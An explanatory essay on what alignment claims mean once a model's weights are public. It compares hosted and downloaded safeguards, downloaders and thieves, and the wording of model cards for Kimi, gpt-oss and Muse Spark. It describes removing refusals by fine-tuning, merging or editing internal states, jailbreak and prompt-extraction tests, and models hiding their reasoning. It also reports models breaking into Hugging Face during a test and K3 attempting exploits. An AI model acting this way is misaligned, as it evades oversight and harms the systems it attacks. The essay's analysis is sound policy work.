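# What an alignment claim means once a model's weights are public

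## Weights, training stages and the meanings of "aligned"

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on without telling the developer. Developers of open-weight models often make an alignment claim, a statement that the model acts as intended or according to stated values. A developer can monitor and correct a model that it runs as a service, but it can't do this for copies on other people's machines. People in the field disagree about what, if anything, an alignment claim still guarantees once the weights are public.

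### What training does to the weights

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a fixed sequence of operations, mostly multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each token that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI whose weights went public in early November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion of them. At sixteen bits each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, or 1.4 terabytes after rounding to four bits, which is still far too large for a home computer. The file contains only numbers, with no written rule such as "do not help with weapons" and no part labelled "safety". Every stage of training works on largely the same numbers.

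Pretraining comes first. The developer starts from random numbers, feeds in an enormous body of text and, at each position, scores the model by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write θ for all the weights together and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of a text. The quantity to bring down is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A computer works out which small change to each weight would lower L, makes that change, and repeats with the next batch of text:

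θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is a small step size, and ∇L(θ) lists how L responds to a change in each weight. This training produces a base model. The model has learned much about chemistry, code, law and gossip, because all of these help to predict text, but it has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as an exam paper would. Whether "aligned" can apply to such a model at all is a separate dispute.

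Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Part of it applies the same formula to conversations in which the assistant answers as the developer wants, including by refusing. Another part is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a scoring procedure gives it a reward r(x, y), and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The score can come from human raters, a second model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. During post-training the model learns most of the behaviour its users notice, such as following instructions, keeping a certain tone and declining certain requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the product of further post-training. Moonshot started from its earlier K3, replaced some of the internal layers with ones that need less computation and, as IT之家 reports, ran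 large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of use.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. It uses the same mathematics as the original training, but somebody else chooses the examples. Any holder (anyone who has a copy of the weights) with the hardware can do to K3.1 Pro roughly what Moonshot did to K3, and Moonshot's licence permits it. People may use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, though a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. The changed copy is called a derivative, and its maker often publishes it too.

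The order of the training stages matters. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that refusal training teaches a model not to use some of what it learned in pretraining but leaves that knowledge in the weights. It calls refusal a thin layer on top. The phrase is figurative, since the file has no such layer, but a developer does build up a model's knowledge over trillions of tokens and its habit of refusing over far fewer examples. The explainer also describes experiments in which researchers changed what the pretraining text said about AI and found that the finished assistant behaved differently. Post-training weakened this effect but did not erase it. So the various things people call alignment can enter at different stages.

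### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

When someone asks a model on a hosted service for working ransomware, the model is only one of several checks on the request. The person has an account, so the operator has an email address and perhaps a payment card. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to sort requests, can block the message before it reaches the main model. If the message passes, the operator's software adds its own standing instructions and sends everything to the model, which may refuse because of its post-training. If the model answers, an output filter can withhold the answer. The operator also keeps logs, and although it may not notice one odd question, it may close the account after forty in a week. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses automated systems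 to screen queries for hacking and biological-weapons risks and can shut accounts down.

Now give the same person a downloaded copy. There is no account, no filter on either side and no log that anyone else can read. The person writes the standing instructions too. The request goes straight to the model, and the one protection left is the trained refusal, which consists of numbers that the person is free to edit. (How much of it survives editing is a question for experiment.)

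The refusal is a model-level safeguard, so it is stored in the weights and copied with them. The filters, the logs and the account ban are system-level safeguards, which sit around the model and can be applied only by an operator. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes other protections that are lost when weights are released. A hosted service can watermark the model's output, but someone running their own copy can leave the watermark out. A developer who learns of misuse cannot trace it to a source. A host that finds a flaw can fix it for every user at once, while a fix to open weights helps only those who install it. Z.ai, which itself publishes the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

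Safeguards can be added back to a downloaded model. Few people own the hardware to run Kimi's 2.8 trillion weights, so many will use it through a company's service, where that company can restore filters and account checks. Tse and colleagues expect the cost of hardware to concentrate misuse of the largest open models among well-resourced actors. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and Nvidia warn businesses that they may have to supply these controls themselves. The two companies write that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Each operator decides whether to use any, and an operator who wants the model to write ransomware will run it without them.

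### Open-weight, open-source and how strong open models are

People often call all of these models "open source". Tse and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developer has released neither the training data nor the tools used for training. They treat openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which argues against restricting open models, distinguishes open weights, which let anyone suitably equipped run the model, from open source, which lets them build a similar one. The difference matters considerably for an alignment claim, because someone with only the weights can see how the model behaves but not what the developer tried to teach it or what else was in the training text. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo either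 kind of release once thousands of people have copied the files.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is, on most measures, the strongest model that people can download. On 27 October, when Moonshot still offered it only as a service, the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 on the new fifth version of its Intelligence Index. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best models already available for download scored 32. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, which raised the top score among downloadable models by 14 points. Later that month, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

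How far behind open models are depends a good deal on the test. The gap was 3 points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one. For the new version, Artificial Analysis added a set of scientific research tasks and moved 60% of the index to private questions or hidden answers, and either change could explain the difference. Kimi is weak on hard knowledge and science. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of a thousand very difficult questions, while Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at a computer's command line, the highest score of all the models measured. Ordinary users notice less of a gap. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Kimi ranked 29th in late November with a rating of 1482, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By the usual formula for such ratings,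 1 / (1 + 10^(−45/400)), voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and plans to publish the weights once its safety work is complete, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, announced its M4 on 3 December and hopes to release the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews, as Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports. Both companies were already offering the models as services. Offering the service before the weights makes sense if they regard publishing the weights as the step they cannot correct afterwards.

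### Three things "aligned" can mean

Developers who call a model aligned often mean that it refuses harmful requests. This is the easiest sense to measure, because an evaluator can send the model several hundred requests it should decline and count the refusals. The count covers only one kind of prompt and does not show why the model refuses or how it behaves on other prompts.

"Aligned" can also mean that the model does what its operator or user intends. Such a model follows instructions as they were meant, does not fake a test result to finish a task, and does not delete a database when asked for more disk space. A model that never refuses could do very well by this standard. The ransomware request shows how the two senses differ. On a hosted service, the user wants ransomware but the operator wants the model to decline, and developers commonly train models to put the operator's instructions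 above the user's. On a downloaded copy, the operator and the user are often the same person. A model that writes the ransomware is then doing what its operator intends, and the developer's intentions are no longer relevant.

In its most demanding sense, "aligned" means that the model has stable values or goals of its own. Whether or not a model can have values in the way a person does, the claim predicts its behavior. For example, the model will be honest on topics that no one tested, where its instructions give no guidance, and when nobody seems to be checking. Refusals would then be one consequence of the values among many. But "stable" is ambiguous, and this matters when the weights are public. A disposition can hold against every clever prompt and still give way when someone changes the weights. Few people would call a person's honesty fake because brain surgery could make them a liar.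 However, strangers can modify public weights far more easily than they can operate on someone's brain.

Retraining may affect each of these differently. Microsoft and Nvidia warn, according to Help Net Security, that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A copy changed in that way refuses less but is just as useful to whoever runs it. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on common, harmless data sometimes erodes safeguards unintentionally. If a business wanted to keep the refusals, the model is then also less aligned with that business's intentions. The effect on values is harder to predict. Training the refusals away might also disturb a model's honesty if it refuses out of some general disposition, but might disturb very little else if refusing is a separate habit.

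Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and describes the model as aligned. A week later, someone posts a modified copy that writes ransomware the original refused to write. Was the developer's description false, out of date, or about something else?

The developer's description of the model as aligned was false if it promised anything about the model in public hands, since the developer could foresee that somebody would retrain it. The original file is unchanged and still refuses what it refused before, so "out of date" is a poor fit for the description. Anyone can confirm that the file is unchanged if the developer signed it cryptographically. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend this check before any testing of behaviour: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If the description covered only that file, it still holds, because the retrained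 copy is a different model, but a reader who took it as reassurance about what is now in circulation was mistaken. The three senses of "aligned" also give different verdicts on the copy. It no longer refuses, so it is not aligned in that sense, but it may serve its new operator as faithfully as the original served the developer. If "aligned" refers to values, either the copy has different values or the original had none deep enough to survive a week's retraining.

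## What a downloader shares with a thief, and what differs

Open release gives every user almost exactly the same power over the model that a thief would have. The person who posts a retrained copy a week after release needs nothing from the developer except the files, and a thief who had stolen the same files could have made the same copy. Downloaders and thieves differ much more in which version of the model they get and in how many of them there are.

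### What anyone can do with the files

A downloader and a thief can both run the model unwatched, as did the person who asked a downloaded copy for ransomware. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes two things a thief needs besides the weights. The first is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The second is the architecture, the arrangement of operations that the weights fit into, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. After that, RAND wrote, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". Neither a downloader nor a thief has to pay for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

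The holder also writes the standing instructions and can see the model's internal states, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces between reading a prompt and choosing a token. A hosted service normally returns only the text. A holder can record the numbers, or change them partway through the calculation to change the answer without altering the weights. Tse and colleagues count this access among the benefits of openness, because some alignment research is impossible without it. The same access helps someone trying to get around the model's refusals.

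Retraining also requires the weights, because each training step starts from their current values. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the company can inspect the examples and keep the resulting weights on its own machines. Tse and colleagues note that customers can still override a hosted model's guardrails through such services, so hosted fine-tuning differs less from retraining a private copy than it may seem.

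Merging combines two models by arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version, someone with models A and B of the same architecture averages each pair of corresponding numbers:

θ_new = (1 − λ) θ_A + λ θ_B

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of each model. A downloader can do this more easily than a thief because people have published many derivatives of popular open models, while a stolen closed model may have no public relatives.

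Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and keep them forever, as with any other file. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, more scope for customising, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor use. All of these except broader access apply equally to a stolen copy.

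### Why nobody can recall a release

Moonshot could delete Kimi K3.1 Pro from every page it controls, and existing copies would still work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

Stolen weights are also hard to get back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In principle, police who caught a thief quickly might seize every copy, but after a public release nobody has a complete list of who has one.

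Permanence matters partly because people keep finding new uses for old weights. A model that seems harmless at release may do more once somebody invents better tools or retraining methods. A developer that runs the model as a service can respond when that happens, but one that publishes the weights has to plan for it before release. Honest users also gain from permanence. A hospital that builds on a downloaded model can't lose it to a price rise or a trade dispute. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that the Chinese government may fear relying on foreign technology that someone could cut off in a crisis. A downloaded copy removes most of that worry.

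### How release and theft differ

The developer chooses which version to release and when, and can train in refusals and test the model first. A thief takes whatever is on the server, which may be a base model or a half-finished experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI disclosed that the models, one of them not yet released, had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. If OpenAI had trained that reduction into separate weights, anyone who stole those weights would have had fewer refusals to remove. Release is safer than theft in this respect, though the advantage shrinks if downloaders can easily undo the refusal training.

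Release is worse than theft in the number of people it reaches. A theft puts the model in the hands of one group, unless the group posts it online, in which case the theft becomes a release that nobody prepared. Publication makes the model available to hobbyists and intelligence agencies on the same day. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is the highly motivated ones. But unskilled users don't have to do the work themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Even a few thieves can be dangerous, since the people able to steal a well-guarded model are likely to be among the most capable attackers.

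Defenders can download public weights too. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, guardrails on closed Claude models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported. Stolen weights held by someone else would not have helped it.

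A downloader usually gets documentation, working code and a licence along with the weights. The documentation and code save effort for honest and dishonest users alike, and the downloader doesn't have to guess at the architecture, as a thief may. The licence restrains people who have something to lose by breaking it, but a thief has already shown little concern for such consequences. Even among downloaders its effect fades, because people who upload derivatives do not reliably keep the original restrictions, according to Tse and colleagues.

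A thief also has reason to hide the model, because selling access could expose the theft. The copy may therefore stay with the thief and do less widespread harm, but nobody outside can study it or prepare for it. Downloaders often publish their derivatives, which spreads the unsafe ones but also lets researchers and the original developer see what people have made. A developer's secrecy can also be a motive for theft. Lohn said that China would have to steal Mythos, an Anthropic model that the public could not try in April 2026, to find out what it could do. Theft isn't necessary to learn what Kimi can do, because its weights are public.

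Downloaders and thieves both need hardware to run a model. A downloader without machines big enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro can rent them openly or pay a company that already runs the model. A thief who rents machines risks being noticed by their owner. But the cost of hardware does little to stop the thieves that closed developers fear most, intelligence services, because they can find big enough machines more easily than a hobbyist can.

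### Why closed developers guard their weights

RAND based its study on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies and government security specialists. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to gain access to a company's weights and defined five levels of security. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

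They concentrated on weights because a developer's data, computing and research all go into them, and because a company can realistically secure them. Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the weights directly, and terabytes are hard to move out of a building unnoticed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques behind AI models, which are harder to contain because they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The paper adds that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A developer that publishes weights gives away those hints too.

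Companies have always had a commercial reason to prevent theft of model weights, and RAND adds public security as another. The security reason rests on what someone who holds the weights can do to the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* justified its measures against theft because "the release of model weights may enable the removal of any safeguards", where "release" evidently includes theft. Google DeepMind (2025) later wrote that access to weights allows the removal of "most safeguards". Neither statement depends on how the person got access.

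A closed developer's assurances therefore depend partly on its security, because filters and account bans protect the public only while nobody has stolen the weights. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that the United States could not protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. If he is right, the strongest states can get closed models anyway, and the decision to publish mainly affects whether everyone else can get them.

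### Can theft be dangerous and release safe?

Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models closed. Both signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A critic could call this inconsistent, arguing that if theft is dangerous because the thief can strip the safeguards and use the model unwatched, then publication must be dangerous too, because it gives many more people the same ability.

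A developer that gives away some models can still object to theft, just as a bakery that gives away yesterday's bread can object to burglary. A company loses its investment and its lead when its work is stolen, and it can complain about that without believing that the public is in danger. But developers also say that theft would endanger the public, and the bakery comparison doesn't address that claim.

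The best reply is that the two judgements concern models of different capability. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible at harm, a test called malicious fine-tuning. Its safety advisers concluded that even then the model did not reach "High", a danger level in OpenAI's own risk framework, for biological and chemical harm or for hacking. On that evidence, the public would have had little to fear from a thief who took gpt-oss-120b a week before its release.

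Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a closed developer, takes a similar view. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to gain from scrutiny of open rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model without extra protections could pose severe risk.

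This reply gives a condition that one can check. Suppose a developer thinks that the theft of a model above some level of capability would endanger the public. If only the danger from misuse counts, the developer is consistent when it is unwilling to publish models above that level. Its limit for publishing should probably be some way below that level, because publication reaches more people than theft does. The main argument for publishing above it is that release helps defenders while theft doesn't. That may hold in some fields, but Amodei doubts it for biology, where an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly and the defence would take years. Lohn thinks it is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders benefit more in cybersecurity.

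But capability varies by task, and the gap between an open model and a closed one can be small on the tasks that matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. A gap that small can't make it a grave matter to steal one model and safe to publish the other. The reply still holds if both models were below the dangerous level, but then stealing the closed one would not have been a grave biological risk either. Kimi K3.1 Pro also complicates the reply, because it trails the best closed models overall but leads them at command-line work. A developer therefore needs a separate S and R for each kind of harm.

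The capability reply can't fully explain the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In the text given by the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to guarding the weights until they publish or securely delete them. They need not guard a model that is less capable than one people can already download, which fits the capability reply. But suppose a signatory has a model well ahead of every downloadable one, as Kimi was on 3 November. The signatory must guard the weights that day, but the duty ends if it publishes them on the 4th, even though the model's capability is the same on both days.

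A developer that plans to publish a model's weights still has good reason to guard them while safety tests might lead it to change the model or keep it closed. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations. A theft before then would have denied Z.ai the choice of whether to release them. The Code separately requires signatories to judge whether the risks are acceptable before they put a model on the market. Once a developer has decided to publish the model unchanged, though, a theft the night before release does the public almost no harm.

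Measuring danger against what is already available also creates a problem. OpenAI defended its release partly by its low marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. The next developer can cite gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up like this even when each release looks acceptable. Unless a developer fixes S independently of what its rivals have published, R can keep rising without anyone deciding that it should.

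So a developer can consistently guard one model and publish another, provided that the published one stays below the danger threshold after someone removes its safeguards. Such a release is safe because of what the model can't do. Its trained refusals don't support the safety argument, since OpenAI's test assumes an attacker who trains against them. A developer that also calls the model aligned must be claiming something other than that strangers can safely have the weights.

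| Power or difference | Downloader | Thief | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model unwatched | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Setting its instructions | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Reading and altering internal states | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Merging | Yes, often with many published relatives | Yes, but perhaps with no compatible model | Release gives slightly more power |
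| Copying | Yes, openly | Yes, in secret | Release spreads copies further |
| Keeping it for ever | Yes | Yes, unless police seize every copy | Release is harder to reverse |
| Version obtained | The one the developer prepared | Whatever was on the server | Release is safer |
| Number of holders | Anyone | Few, unless the thief posts the files | Release allows more misuse and more defence |
| Documentation, tools and licence | Usually all three | Perhaps none | Release makes both good and bad uses easier |
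| Openness about changes | Often publishes derivatives | Has reason to hide | Release spreads unsafe copies but lets others study them |
| Hardware for the largest models | Can rent openly or use a hosting company | Needs private machines or risks exposure | Cost limits hobbyists more than states |

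## How developers describe the alignment of the open models they ship

Developers describe an open model in its model card, licence and release post. The model card, which is distributed with the files, covers the model's purpose, training, testing and known faults. The licence sets the terms for people who download the model, and the release post announces and promotes it. In these documents, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot AI write mostly about safety policies, safeguards and capabilities, and seldom about alignment. Other developers of open models, including Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, may use quite different wording.

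### Claims about default behaviour

In the August 2025 card for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI writes that the models "are designed to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default". The claim covers the files as OpenAI published them, so later changes to a model's behavior don't make it false. People can test those files against OpenAI's own policies, the standard given in the claim. None of the releases that OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 is an open-weight successor to these models.

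The card uses the word "alignment" in "deliberative alignment", the name of a training method. OpenAI used this method to teach the models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice, resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal), and rank conflicting instructions. The name describes what OpenAI was trying to do, which is a weaker claim than saying the resulting models are aligned.

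OpenAI supports the claim about defaults with tests on the unmodified models, in which a second model graded their answers to requests that the policies forbid. On the standard set of requests, both gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI's recent models all scored too well on that set for the results to distinguish them, so the company added longer and less straightforward conversations, on which gpt-oss mostly did significantly better than o4-mini. The smaller gpt-oss model did worse than o4-mini on illicit and violent requests. Against known jailbreaks, the open models and o4-mini were about equal. At its release, gpt-oss could fairly have been called about as aligned as a comparable closed model, if "aligned" means refusing forbidden requests.

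Both gpt-oss models were generally worse than o4-mini at prioritizing conflicting instructions. OpenAI trained them to put the system message, which whoever runs the model can write, above instructions from an app's developer, and to put those above the user's. In one test, a user tried to extract the hidden system message. In another, the user tried to make the model write "access granted" when the system message forbade it. OpenAI writes that it needs more research to understand why the models scored lower. A business that puts "never reveal this password" in the system message may get less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini. OpenAI points out that the business can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks it encounters, but this takes more skill than writing a system message.

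Following a safety policy also doesn't make a model reliable about facts. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 91%, against 75% for o4-mini, all without web access. OpenAI attributes the difference to size, since smaller models know less, but a smaller model could also decline to answer more often. The 120b model got 17% right, so it apparently left only about 5% unanswered. A user who expected an "aligned" model to admit when it doesn't know something would be disappointed, even though a wrong answer isn't a lie.

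Meta makes a stronger claim about the defaults of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion for each token, and can run on two linked desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports "additional safety post-training", which the company added because open weights "carry their own considerations". *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the Meta team behind the PyTorch software for building AI models, says this training is meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails".

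Meta has evidently planned for people who ask a downloaded copy of its model for ransomware. Its claim covers a model running without its filters, but not one that someone has retrained, because retraining produces a different model. Meta also reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", which limits the claim to the categories it tested. The PyTorch team goes further and calls the model "a top open source choice for safety", a ranking that depends on which tests and rival models one picks.

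In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to reach its "high risk" category before safeguards were applied. It then added several layers of protection and released Muse Spark as the hosted model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta can't count on the layers outside the model for Muse Spark Open, a later version with public weights, but it writes that this version met its thresholds for release. Muse Spark Open could have met them because it lacked the dangerous capability, or because its trained refusals kept users from reaching that capability. Only a lack of capability would still protect anyone after somebody trained the refusals away. Meta's release post doesn't make clear which of these it relied on, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

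The same report on the hosted model covers deception, understanding of the user's intent, and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the task properly). Meta found low deception rates and little reward hacking. These findings are much more direct evidence than a count of refusals of whether a model does what people intend, and perhaps of whether it has stable values. Meta's release post for the open version includes nothing comparable.

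The PyTorch team makes one claim about intentions, which is that Muse Spark Open explains what it is about to do in a separate commentary, "so you can always know what it's doing and why". That would be very useful in a model that acts on somebody's computer, but "always" is too strong. OpenAI found that training directly against "bad thoughts" could teach models to hide their thinking while still misbehaving, so it put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI also warns that this text may contain false statements and language outside its safety policies. A model's stated intention is good evidence of what it will do only if someone has checked that the two match.

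### Claims about missing capability

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 with a claim about what the model can't do. According to The Indian Express, the company removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It said it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored below a similar version without these measures but above its predecessor. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called the account frank and unusual for a model launch, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out.

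The promise not to extend the frontier rules out only a model that is better at hacking than all others, presumably including closed ones. A developer can therefore keep the promise while publishing a model that is very good at hacking, and can publish a better one each time a competitor advances the frontier.

Tests of the earlier Kimi K3 show that a model well behind the frontier can still do considerable damage. In an assessment published by NIST, the US standards agency, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models most capable at hacking reached 28.5. Yet K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, as TechInformed reports, and the agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody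 had given it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would often be harder.

Capability is also separate from willingness, so Moonshot could make K3.1 Pro less skilled at hacking without making it more reluctant to use its remaining skill. The agencies found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, introduced K3 as the company's "most capable model to date". Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), does use the verb "align", but about technical details that the company was settling with the companies that would host the model.

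It is also unclear which text Moonshot filtered. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so if Moonshot filtered only the material used after K3, the new model could still retain what K3 had learned from its pretraining text. "Removed from the training corpus" could then mean less than a reader would suppose.

OpenAI also claims that gpt-oss lacks certain capabilities. It filtered text about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, reusing filters built for GPT-4o, and it reports that gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger level even after malicious fine-tuning. This kind of claim is better than Moonshot's in one respect, because the "High" threshold doesn't rise when a rival releases a stronger model. OpenAI also argues that gpt-oss adds little risk beyond that of models already available, but this argument has the same weakness as Moonshot's promise, since the standard loosens as rivals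 release stronger models.

Some missing skills take more work to teach a model than others, so a developer who makes this kind of claim has to measure how much work the skill takes.

### Retraining as a threat and as a selling point

In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that attackers could retrain the model to "directly optimize for harm", but it also counts the freedom to modify an open model among its most useful properties. It concludes that safety testing before a release should cover a reasonable range of the changes an attacker could make, so it trained its own harmful copies of gpt-oss-120b.

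In its release post, Meta presents retraining as a feature. It invites users to "further tune the model" with TorchTitan, a program for large-scale training, and the PyTorch team is "excited to see how far the PyTorch community can take it". Apart from the remark about "considerations", the post has nothing like OpenAI's warning and mentions no tests of changed copies. Meta may still have run such tests, since companies don't usually put bad news in a release post and Meta promised a full evaluation report later.

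The missing warning matters most to honest users. A business that tunes Muse Spark Open on its own code may not know Tse and colleagues' point that tuning on even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The post could have added a sentence advising users to test the refusals again after tuning.

Moonshot published a comparison of two versions it trained itself, one with the hacking material filtered out and one with it left in. The comparison shows how the filtering affected Moonshot's model, but not how much hacking skill someone else could add to the published weights. OpenAI's experiment tried to find that out for gpt-oss.

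### Why OpenAI wrote a model card and not a system card

OpenAI publishes system cards for models that it runs itself. These can describe a model together with the filters, monitoring and account rules around it. OpenAI says it chose the term "model card" for gpt-oss because many different people will build and maintain the systems that use the models, and those people "will also make and implement their own decisions" about safety.

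The choice of title limits OpenAI's claims to the model itself. When the company runs a model, it can test roughly what users will encounter, because every request passes through the same protections. It can't do this for gpt-oss because there is no single gpt-oss system. A hospital might filter every question and answer, while a hobbyist running the same file might filter nothing.

OpenAI's model card also leaves some safety work to those who deploy the models. In some contexts, OpenAI writes, developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections on its own services. OpenAI says they should filter, moderate or summarise the chain of thought before users see it. It also says they should use the chat format in which it trained the models, since the models perform best in it. OpenAI used the same format to teach the models which instructions take priority,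 so they may follow that order less reliably in a different one. OpenAI adds that the models are not meant for diagnosing or treating disease, which leaves a hospital that uses them to prevent such use.

There are good reasons to divide safety work between developer and deployer. A hospital knows its patients, staff and legal duties, and OpenAI could not test gpt-oss for every possible use. But an operator who wants ransomware will ignore advice to add safeguards. Meta designed its extra training for this problem, on the assumption that nobody has added guardrails. OpenAI's refusal training also helps, but a deployer who reads only the advice about extra safeguards could think that somebody responsible will always be in charge.

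Companies that distribute other developers' models also leave testing to deployers. In its own card for Kimi K3, NVIDIA calls repeated testing "essential" before deployment. The same sentence appears in *Muse Glimmer*, NVIDIA's card for a much smaller model from Meta, so it is evidently standard text. The advice is sensible, but NVIDIA also lists K3's training and testing data as "Undisclosed" and notes that Moonshot's card doesn't identify the pretraining datasets. NVIDIA's card therefore gives deployers little help in working out where K3 most needs testing.

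### Which file the description covers

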